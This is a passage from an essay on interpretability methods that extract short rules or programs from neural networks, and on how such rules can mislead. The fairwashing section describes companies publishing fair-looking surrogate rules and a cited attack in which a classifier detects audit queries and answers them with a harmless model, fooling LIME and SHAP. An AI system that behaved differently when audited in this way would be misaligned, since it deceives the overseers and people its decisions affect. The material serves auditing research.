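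On this view, "(a + b) mod 113" is a true explanation of the fully trained network at the computational level. It is also useful, since it predicts every answer and omits details that vary between networks. The reply succeeds as long as the person who gives the rule claims no more than this. But the rule doesn't explain why the network gave a particular answer if "why" means what inside the network led to it, because that is a question about the algorithm.

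The rule can also be false at Marr's computational level, which covers what a system computes and why. A single wrong answer from the network within the rule's stated range refutes it, so "(a + b) mod 113" is false of the network that had only memorised its training pairs. The rule has to state its range because "the model adds" may be true of a language model for two-digit numbers and false for twenty-digit ones. There is less reason to expect correct answers outside the tested range if the model uses a collection of heuristics than if it uses an algorithm. A rule can also get the purpose wrong, as "brake if and only if r" did for a braking network that ignores the light.

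A rule with intermediate steps, such as "add the last digits, carry, then add the tens", is a claim at the algorithmic level, even if the analyst calls it high-level. This rule is false if no quantity inside the network represents the carried digit, or if changing that quantity does not change the tens as the rule predicts. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is also a description at this level, although it specifies less of the computation than the clock or pizza algorithms do. It would be false of a network that stored all the answers in a table.

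It is hard to say when two networks use the same algorithm, because an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and the paper argues that defining equivalence without such a level leads to absurd results. Under the paper's definition, the clock and the pizza differ if the description includes how the two points are combined, and could be the same if it leaves this out.

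Their test does not require anyone to know the algorithm. For each of two networks, it creates a variant by altering components that don't contribute to the task. It then checks whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks work differently, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they share an interpretation, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. In n rounds with two comparisons each, let s be the number of times that the variant is closer. The score is

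1 − |s/n − 1|,

which is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer exactly half the time.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so one short rule summarises them all. Scores were high between networks with the same procedure and intermediate between networks with different sorting procedures. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The test thus separated procedures that were hard to tell apart by their outputs, and it gave some indication of how different the procedures were.

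They also compared language models of different sizes on completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, they relied on those same studies to decide which components they could safely alter. If those studies missed part of a circuit, some of the variants would no longer implement the original algorithm, and the scores would be less reliable.

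## Short rules built from a network's internals

Shortening "c or (p and not c)" to "c or p" removes information about the mechanism of braking network B. Several methods are designed to keep rules short without this loss by using short descriptions of a network's units, activations or weights, not just its outputs. Some researchers train networks whose units are logical clauses from the start.

### Networks that are formulas

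In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x. "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "x or y" has the value x + y, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1.

A network unit can compute these connectives exactly. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, gives the condition. Suppose that k of a unit's inputs have weight 1 and n have weight −1, and that the unit adds a bias b and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The unit then computes

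- the "and" of its inputs if b = 1 − k
- the "or" of its inputs if b = n,

with "not" in front of each input whose weight is −1.

The second hidden unit of network B computes p − c and replaces negative results with zero. It has one weight of 1, one of −1 and a bias of 0, which equals 1 − k, so it represents the clause "p and not c". The output unit adds the two hidden values with a bias of 0, which equals n, so it represents an "or". Network B therefore translates to "c or (p and not c)", while network A translates to "c or p". An analyst can get both formulas from the weights without sampling any states, and each formula matches the steps its network computes.

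The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic. When c and p are both 0.4, "c or p" has the value 0.8 and "c or (p and not c)" has the value 0.4. These are the values of c and p on the foggy evening when network A brakes and network B drives on. Formulas in Łukasiewicz logic therefore preserve a difference that ordinary simplification would remove.

Training rarely produces such tidy weights, so Leandro pushes them towards whole numbers. With one training method, this succeeded in all ten runs on one dataset but in none on another. Two other methods always succeeded, but most of the resulting units did not meet the condition, so Leandro had to approximate them. He does not report accuracy before and after rounding on the same networks, so the effect of rounding on accuracy is unknown.

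The only formula he counts as fully exact is "not (body_shape or jacket_colour)", from MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about classifying robots. It was right on 97.2% of the test cases, although the average over ten runs was 71.4%. Even this formula omits a step, because the network computes y = "body_shape or jacket_colour", then "y and y", and then the negation. For yes-or-no inputs, "y and y" is just y, but for y = 0.7 it is 0.4. The formula matches the network exactly for the robots in the dataset, but not for every input the network accepts.

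The short formula has probably lost one of the two clauses in the true MONK-3 rule. Under that rule, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. Twelve of the 432 test robots have an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, so a formula without the second clause would misclassify them. They make up 2.8% of the test set, which matches the formula's remaining error rate. Leandro attributes these errors to noise and says that the formula captures the true rule, but the designers of MONK-3 put their noise in the training labels. The network lost the sword clause too, so the omission does not make the formula a worse account of the network.

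### What rounding costs a policy

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) apply a similar idea to policies. Their network has a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units, one for each action. It represents true as 1 and false as −1. During training the weights can take any value, so some inputs can affect a unit more than others. After training, the researchers remove connections that seem unnecessary, change every remaining weight to 6 or −6, and translate each unit into a clause.

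One of their failures shows what rounding can remove. In a task about opening doors in a corridor, the unit for one action combined three conditions:

| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 7 | 1.29 × −0.51 = −0.66 | 6 × −1 = −6 |
| Condition 9 | 0.76 × 0.92 = 0.70 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Condition 11 | 4.33 × −0.78 = −3.38 | 6 × −1 = −6 |
| Bias | 2.05 | 12 |
| Total | −1.29 | 6 |

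A positive total selects the action. Condition 9 is true, but the trained network gives it too little weight to outweigh the others. After rounding, the unit becomes "7 or 9 or 11", so condition 9 alone is enough to select the action. The rules then select two actions at once.

In blackjack, the extracted rules won 40.79% of hands, compared with 42.17% for the network before processing. The policy's actions changed more than its win rate. The network's preferred action differed from a reference strategy in 20.00% of states, and the rules' preferred action differed from it in 27.92%, so the translation must have changed the action in at least 7.9% of states on average.

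Results were better on the corridor task, which 26 of 32 training runs solved. Of those 26, 25 yielded rules that also solved it in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it. They edited the clauses by hand and translated them back into weights, and the network solved the new task without further training. This was possible because the clauses were the steps the network itself computes, and not just rules that agreed with it on recorded states.

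For tasks with one best action per state, the researchers remove a connection if the agent's path stays the same. This test doesn't show whether the removal changes what the agent would do in states off that path. The conditions in the corridor rules are themselves outputs of another network, which takes the grid in front of the agent as input. Baugh and colleagues define each condition by the smallest set of observations that fits. The clauses show how the policy combines its conditions, but the meaning of each condition still depends on a shortest consistent rule.

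### A readable copy of an unreadable policy

The readable network in the corridor example was itself the policy, but a readable network can also be a copy of another policy. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained networks of "and" and "or" units to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 planning tasks, such as driving a truck along an icy road, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*. Some copies learned only the action the original policy chose, and others learned the value it assigned to every action. They also tried two vocabularies. One had a separate signal for each value of each variable, and the other used conditions from the task description, such as "y is at most 5".

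The table gives averages for the version of each policy that did best in a safety check, an attempt to prove that no possible run reaches a forbidden state before the goal.

| Policy | Literals per rule | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that failed | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | – | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Copy of actions, separate values | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
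| Copy of actions, task conditions | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Copy of values, separate values | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Copy of values, task conditions | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Better vocabulary made the rules about eight times shorter without reducing performance, and the shorter rules were easier to check. The largest drop in checking time was from 22,528 seconds for a teacher to 43 seconds for its copy. But the whole policy is much larger than a single six-literal rule, because each network has between 128 and 512 units in its logical layer and chooses an action by adding up numerical weights for the rules that are true.

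The copy acts by following these rules, but they are only a surrogate for the teacher's mechanism. On one task, the best copy reached the goal in about 20 percentage points more runs than its teacher, so the two cannot have been following the same policy. On another, Putrich and colleagues proved a copy safe although its teacher was unsafe. An operator gets the proof and the explanation only by replacing the teacher with the copy.

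### Rules over a language model's activations

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the original network in place. They study language models trained on other researchers' datasets to sort short texts, for example into spam and ordinary messages. At each word of a text, they translate the model's internal state into scores for the words in its vocabulary and keep the top three. If "hate" is in the top three at any point, the variable "hate" is on, even if the text does not contain the word.

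They then choose the variables that differ most between the model's two answers and fit a rule to them. The rule is either a logical formula with at most five literals or a scorecard that adds a weight for each variable that is on. To see how much a short rule needs, they vary the number of variables from 1 to 32 and the last layer that can supply them from 14 to 23. For each combination, they fit a new scorecard and measure its fidelity on texts they did not use for fitting. The table shows some of these scorecards, along with others built from 16 words in the text itself.

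| Task | 1 variable, layers 14–23 | 16 variables, layers 14–23 | 16 variables, layer 14 only | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 93.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.0% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

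Average fidelity was 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with 16. Always giving the more common answer would have scored between 50.0% and 57.2%. Adding layers made little difference, which suggests that much of the relevant information is already in layer 14. In three of the tasks, a direct reading at that layer agrees with the model's final answer only 55% to 60% of the time, so the answer is not yet readable there.

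However, a model may not use all the information in a layer. Gao and colleagues changed only the text, not the activations. They deleted the words where the most influential variable had appeared and checked whether the model's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did 12.45 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words. On film reviews, the prediction was right 51% of the time, against 39% for random deletions. As they acknowledge, deleting a word can change many variables at once, so this test does not isolate the effect of any one.

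In another experiment, they trained a much smaller network to guess the 16 variables from the text and put its guesses into the same scorecard. The guesses were wrong on about 3.7 variables per text on average, yet average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. After further training on the large model's answers, the smaller network was wrong on about 4.2 variables, and fidelity reached 93.3%. High fidelity therefore cannot show that the large model reaches its answers through those variables, because guesses with errors predicted its answers better than the correct values did.

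Other ways of reading the activations gave different variables but similar fidelity. On four tasks, fidelity averaged 89.9% with the main method, 90.8% with a simpler translation into words and 91.7% with features from sparse autoencoders. The main method's advantage was readability, since 63 of the 64 variables it selected were complete English words, compared with 24 for the simpler translation.

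To test whether "hate" is a step in the computation, a researcher would need to run an interchange intervention on the corresponding direction in the activations. The scorecard already gives the amount by which the score should change.

### From hidden states to code

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, built MIPS, a system that turns recurrent networks into Python programs. It first looks for the smallest network that can learn a task, which leaves fewer places to search for the algorithm. It then looks for a pattern of whole numbers or bits in the network's hidden values, tabulates the next state for each combination of hidden state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

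Suppose a network that tracks parity has a single hidden value, which is always close to −0.8 or 0.9. MIPS could relabel these values as 0 and 1 and tabulate how each input changes the state. An input of 1 would switch the state and an input of 0 would leave it alone, so the shortest formula for the table is "state xor input". A network that counted the 1s would have more hidden states and therefore a different table, even if it gave the same answers. Looking inside the network before choosing the shortest formula can therefore distinguish two methods that produce the same answers.

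MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs from examples without access to the networks, solved 30. MIPS works only if a network's hidden values fall into a regular pattern and its table has a short formula, and an accurate network may have neither. Selecting the smallest network that learns a task also favours tidy algorithms, so the success rate of about one half does not show how often a large policy contains a short program.

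### Short descriptions of the weights

A method that describes only the hidden states may leave out how the weights produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide the weights themselves into parts. If W stands for all the weights and P₁ to P_C for the parts, their training objective has the form

‖W − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖² + β × (change in output when only the active parts are kept) + α × (complexity of the active parts).

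The first term makes the parts add up to the network's real weights. The second allows only a few parts to be active on each input and requires them to reproduce the network's output. The third favours simple parts, where a part is simplest if each of its layers reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. The constants α and β set the relative importance of the terms. Preferring few, simple parts is a way of minimising description length, but the description is of the network's internals and must account for all of them.

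Ties can still occur, as in network B. The weights into its hidden layer are 1 from c to the first unit, −1 from c to the second and 1 from p to the second. An analyst can split these weights by signal, with both weights from c in one part and the weight from p in the other, or by unit, with one part that copies c and another that computes "p and not c". In both splits, the parts add up to the real weights, and at most one part has to be active in any state.

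Suppose she measures the size of a part by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which here is √2 for a part with two weights and 1 for a part with one. Splitting by signal uses a part of size √2 when there is only a stopped car and a part of size 1 when there is only a pedestrian. Splitting by unit does the reverse. When both are present, each split can use its smaller part, of size 1. Splitting by unit therefore uses smaller parts on average if lone cars are more common than lone pedestrians, splitting by signal does if they are less common, and the two tie if they are equally common. The simplest explanation of the same weights could then differ between towns, depending on which situation is more common.

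Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. For each input, they give every part an importance g between 0 and 1, multiply the part by a random number between g and 1, and require the output to stay the same. The objective also penalises high importance, which favours descriptions with few important parts. Removing a part with importance 0, fully or partially, must therefore leave the output unchanged, whatever combination of other unimportant parts is removed with it. The search for a short description thus includes a test by intervention. They applied the method to networks that were somewhat larger than before but still small.

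For compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, Gross and colleagues (2024) write a checking program V that takes the weights W and an explanation E and returns a number with the guarantee

V(W, E) ≤ the network's true average accuracy.

The inequality holds even if the explanation is false, in which case V just returns a low number.

A short proof needs knowledge of the mechanism. For example, a network might add 20 yes-or-no signals, each multiplied by its own weight, and brake if the total is at least 0.5. An analyst could prove that it brakes exactly when at least one signal is on by running all 2^20 states, which requires no understanding of the network. She could instead check that each of the 20 weights is at least 0.5, which is enough because any one signal then reaches the threshold and the others can't lower the total. This shorter proof works only for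 networks that reach the answer in this way, so it would fail for one in which some signals cancel others, even if that network gave the right answer in every state.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a short list. The shorter proofs used more knowledge of the mechanism. The main obstacle to short proofs was small errors that follow no pattern. For example, 20 stray contributions to a score, each at most 0.05 in size, usually partly cancel. Without a short account of how they cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of up to 1.

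A compact proof uses a network's internals to guarantee a claim about its accuracy on all inputs in a stated range. It is a less complete account of the mechanism, because it needs only the facts that support its bound. For example, the check on the 20 weights ignores how far each weight exceeds 0.5, although that determines what the network does when a sensor reads 0.4. Failing to find a proof is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong, as the dispute about networks that combine shuffles showed.

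### When any algorithm fits

Interchange interventions seem to offer a more direct test of a short program, but the analyst must first decide which internal quantity corresponds to each step. In a large network, a step such as "is there a pedestrian?" may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue.

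In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm fits every network that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Another, roughly, is that the activations at each layer can be set to produce any output.

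The braking networks show why the first assumption matters and how the trick works. In network B, the hidden values are 1 and 0 whenever there is a stopped car, with or without a pedestrian. The layer does not record whether there is a pedestrian in that case, and no map can recover this information, so "c or p" fails the swaps.

Now change network B slightly. When p − c is negative, let the second unit output a hundredth of it instead of zero, and let the car brake at a total of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The car behaves as before in all four states:

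| c | p | First unit | Second unit | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | drive on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | brake |

The four pairs of hidden values now all differ, so a map can recover p from them. If the second unit is at least zero, the map adds the two units. Otherwise, it adds 100 times the second unit to the first, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the third row. With c and the recovered p as coordinates, "c or p" predicts all 32 swaps correctly, although the second unit still computes almost exactly "p and not c".

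The map does this by reversing the hidden layer's computation. Swapping p in the new coordinates and converting back is the same as changing the input and running the layer again, so a test meant to examine the network's internals becomes another test of its outputs.

A linear map, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, could not have done this. When both a car and a pedestrian are present, the total is 1, and a linear map splits it into a share for c and a share for p. "c or p" predicts that the car will brake if either share alone is inserted into a run on an empty road, so each share must be at least 0.6 for the program to pass. This is impossible because the two shares add up to 1. In network A the total is 2, each signal contributes 1, and the program passes. The test can tell the networks apart because it allows only linear maps.

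Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in practice, using language models with random weights and a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. When the map was flexible enough, an algorithm for the task correctly predicted the result of every swap, although the models could not do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, because the models did not give the algorithm's outputs even on ordinary inputs. The map had learned to produce activations that lead to the right answers.

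Simplicity is therefore needed again, this time as a limit on the map. An analyst who accepts only simple maps can reject algorithms again, but has to justify the limit. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps are the usual choice, but several studies have found information that networks store nonlinearly, which a linear test would miss.

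Hilary Putnam raised a similar difficulty in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the automaton's. David Chalmers replied that the pairing must also hold for states the object could have been in but was not. Interchange interventions already meet this requirement, because they put the network into states that no input would produce. Sutter and colleagues show that the requirement is not enough when the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated.

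One reply is to measure how complex the map must be. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect fit gets simpler as a language model trains. An analyst could report the simplest kind of map that works for the trained network and the simplest kind that works for copies with random weights. A large difference would be evidence that training had put something like the algorithm into the network. The analyst still has to choose a measure of complexity for maps, so the choice of language matters here as it did for formulas. But the comparison with random networks makes it harder to get the desired answer by choosing a convenient measure.

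Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that questions about which computation a system implements are best studied together with generalisation. The test is useful because a map that has only memorised its training examples should fail it. But the map for the altered network B would pass, because it recovers p correctly for every value of the two signals. That map is suspect because it contains the hidden layer's own computation in reverse. A more direct safeguard is to ask how much of the algorithm the map itself carries out, and to credit the network only with the rest.

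### Networks with a known answer

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so an interpretability method can return a wrong one without anyone noticing. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in a small language into transformer weights. The programs do simple tasks, such as counting symbols or sorting a list. Since researchers write the program themselves, they can check whether a method recovers it.

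Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks. Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench to address this. They train a network to give the same results as a known program when they make the same swaps in both, and they penalise it if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still know where each step takes place. Because they fix the mapping between steps and components before training, nobody can later make a wrong algorithm fit by choosing a more flexible mapping.

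Researchers put a short program in each of these networks, so the networks can test whether a method finds such a program, but not whether an ordinary policy contains one. They would best test the preference for short rules if they came in pairs like networks A and B, which produce the same outputs by different steps. A method that reports "c or p" for both would then be wrong about one of them, even if its rule is short and its fidelity is high.

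## Short rules that mislead, and readers who prefer them

When a method reports the same short rule for two different networks, the error is unintentional. A company with something to hide could mislead people deliberately by searching through the rules that roughly fit its model and publishing the most flattering one. Much of the concern about this goes back to two studies from 2019. Both used classifiers that make decisions about people, where unacceptable reasons are easy to identify.

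### A fair-looking copy of an unfair classifier

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained about them. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who get a favourable prediction. The company looks for a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the answer. It picks lists with a low value of

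(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where disagreement is 1 minus the list's fidelity to the classifier. With β = 0, this is ordinary rule extraction. Raising β favours lists that look fair. The researchers set λ to 0.005 or 0.01, so with β = 0 each extra rule has to raise fidelity by at least half a percentage point or a full one. This keeps the lists short.

They tried this on two public datasets. Adult Income has census records of 32,561 Americans and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism has records of 6,167 offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. In the main experiments the classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each dataset, they generated 50 lists under each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the classifier's unfairness, and chose the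 one with the highest fidelity.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the classifier | Unfairness of the chosen list | Fidelity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A tool that measures each input's influence ranked gender second for the income classifier and last for the rule list. For recidivism, race fell from fifth for the classifier to thirteenth for the rule list.

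These lists misstate the classifier's decisions as well as its reasons, and an auditor who required 95% fidelity would have rejected both. But a high threshold gives only limited protection. A list can reduce the gap on the income data from 0.13 to 0.058 by changing the prediction for only 7.2% of one group. If that group makes up a third of the people, this is 2.4% of all predictions, so the list could still have 97.6% fidelity.

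A company that has to satisfy only one person has an easier task, because its list need only agree with the classifier about that person and look fair among similar people. With β = 0.9, Aïvodji and colleagues found a list with no measured unfairness for each of the 2,634 rejected women they considered in the income data.

### The same decisions for a different reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, changed the reasons given for decisions while keeping the decisions almost the same. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 facts about each. They asked 47 law students which facts should be used to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

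Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It was right about 83% of defendants. It consisted of nested if-then rules, so anyone shown the rules could see why it classed a defendant as risky or not. One rule classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The researchers used the classifier's outputs to derive three other sets of rules in the same format. They showed each of 41 students either the classifier's own rules or one of these sets, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

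| Rules shown | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender and the two desired facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| The two desired facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row has about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two. The students had been told that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Rule length does not explain the effect, since the classifier and its most trusted substitute both use simple rules with at most three conditions inside each outer case. In their written comments, the students mostly judged the rules by whether race and gender appeared in them.

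The substitution is possible because the inputs are correlated. In the traffic log described earlier, the light was red exactly when there was a stopped car ahead, so the rule "r or p" matches the braking network at all 1,000 moments, although the network computes "c or p". A company could publish "r or p" as evidence that its cars stop at red lights, even though the cars stop at red lights only when something is in the way.

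Perfect correlation isn't necessary. Suppose the best unrestricted rules disagree with the classifier on a share L of cases, and the best model without the forbidden inputs disagrees with it on a share ε_R. The unrestricted rules then disagree with that model on at most L + ε_R. Suppose also that banning the forbidden inputs makes the best rules for that model worse by ε_A. Going back from the model to the classifier adds at most another ε_R, so Lakkaraju and Bastani conclude that some acceptable-looking rules disagree with the classifier on at most

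L + 2ε_R + ε_A.

If L and ε_R are 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, those rules have a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

An analyst who believes the classifier ignores race and gender could leave them out of the vocabulary and arrive at the rules in the last two rows of the table without intending to deceive anyone. Searching for the shortest rule would not prevent this, because "r or p" and "c or p" are equally long.

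### What an auditor can check

One test compares a rule's fidelity across groups of people. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a large difference can suggest fairwashing, but some difference is inevitable when the rule is imperfect.

A company can also evade this test. Suppose a classifier approves 200 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The company publishes a rule that approves the same people and 70 more women, which reduces the gap to 6 points. The test detects this because the rule's fidelity is 100% for men and 86% for women. But the company could choose a rule that also rejects 35 of the men the classifier approved and approves 35 of the men it rejected. Fidelity is then 86% in both groups, and the gap is still 6 points.

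An auditor who has the classifier's own decisions can ignore the rule and count approvals, which gives 20 points in either case. Counting would not expose the bail rules, because they lead to nearly the same decisions as the classifier, but the auditor could submit the same defendant twice and change only the race. The classifier's answer would change for some defendants, while rules that never mention race must give the same answer.

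This works only if the company's system treats the auditor's queries like any others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a biased classifier is paired with a detector for queries that don't resemble real data. The system answers those queries with a harmless classifier, so two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, report that the biased classifier is fair. The same survey reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations fitted afterwards instead of inspecting the model. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the problem with lower bounds on how far companies can manipulate an audit.

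Researchers who study a neural policy usually have access to the network, so they can run interchange interventions that an outside auditor cannot. Asking more questions helps even without access to the internals. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the bail classifier by asking for separate rules by race or gender, and only one would trust it.

### How much people favour one cause over two

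The bail study shows that people judge rules by what the rules mention. They also prefer simpler explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured this preference with stories about a planet of 750 aliens. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection only the spots. When students chose the most satisfying explanation without knowing how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

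That may have been sound reasoning, since one disease is more likely than two if all three are equally rare. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the last two are independent, about 504 aliens have both (610 × 620 / 750), which makes the pair ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students chose the single disease.

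Across the eight versions, the students did respond to the numbers. But as a group, they chose as though the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). By this estimate, two causes must be about four times as probable as one for people to find the explanations equally good.

The preference also affected what people remembered. In another experiment, students saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, those who still chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%.

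The preference weakened when students were given clear numbers. In a version where 50 aliens had the single disease, 61% of students chose it when they had to work out how many aliens had both of the other diseases. When Lombrozo told a new group that about 73 aliens had both, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one made no significant difference.

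Lombrozo counted causes, which is not quite the same as counting the conditions in a rule. The preference also varies with the situation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, weaker when the causes explained a single effect, and reversed in another arrangement.

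### Predicting a model from its rule

A reader can like a rule and use it to predict a model's behaviour, yet still be wrong about why the model acts. For example, someone might mistake the rule "c or p" for the steps that braking network B follows. Studies of human readers usually measure liking, trust or prediction, none of which shows whether a rule is faithful to the model.

Shorter rules help people somewhat in predicting what a model will do. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed 3,800 people models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People predicted a model's output best when its workings were visible and it used few inputs. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that extra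 lines in a set of rules slowed readers considerably but affected their accuracy much less.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well readers could predict small neural networks that sorted wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. Some of the 340 participants learned from a decision tree that agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. With the tree in view, they predicted the network correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, they were correct 63.9% of the time in both tasks. A reader who applied the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, so most of the errors came from applying it incorrectly.

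Using three levels of questions in the tree instead of two made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about long rules, since even the larger tree could have at most eight endpoints. The researchers had also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

Participants did worse when they had to change the network's answer by editing one property of a case. On the wine task, those who had learned from the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned from a list of numerical weights. The mushroom task showed no significant difference. Rawshan and colleagues observed that tree readers made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's exact thresholds. Moving a value just past a threshold changes the tree's answer but may not change the network's, whose boundary may lie elsewhere. Edited cases can also combine values that rarely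 occur together, so the result is some evidence that readers who predict ordinary cases well do less well on unusual ones.

Rawshan and colleagues scored predictions against the network, whereas *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) scored participants' answers against a readable copy of a game-playing policy. Participants saw the copy and states from Atari games, and were asked which action the agent would take. The test therefore shows whether people can follow the copy, and a participant can get full marks even where the copy and the network disagree. The copy's inputs are 16 features that a network computes from the screen. A reader can apply a condition such as "feature 7 is above 0.3" without knowing what feature 7 represents.

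People can predict what a system will do without knowing the reason, even when the reason is simple. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a supposed AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight was meant to mark that stretch, but the researchers varied whether it covered the stretch fully or only partly. Because there was no actual AI, they knew the correct explanation exactly. Guessing the class would be right 50% of the time.

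| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlight was fully correct, so readers of a faulty explanation could not tell how well they had understood. The experiment used highlights rather than rules, but someone reading an extracted rule is in a similar position.

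*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which surveys experiments on explanations, reports that rule-based explanations often persuaded people to rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

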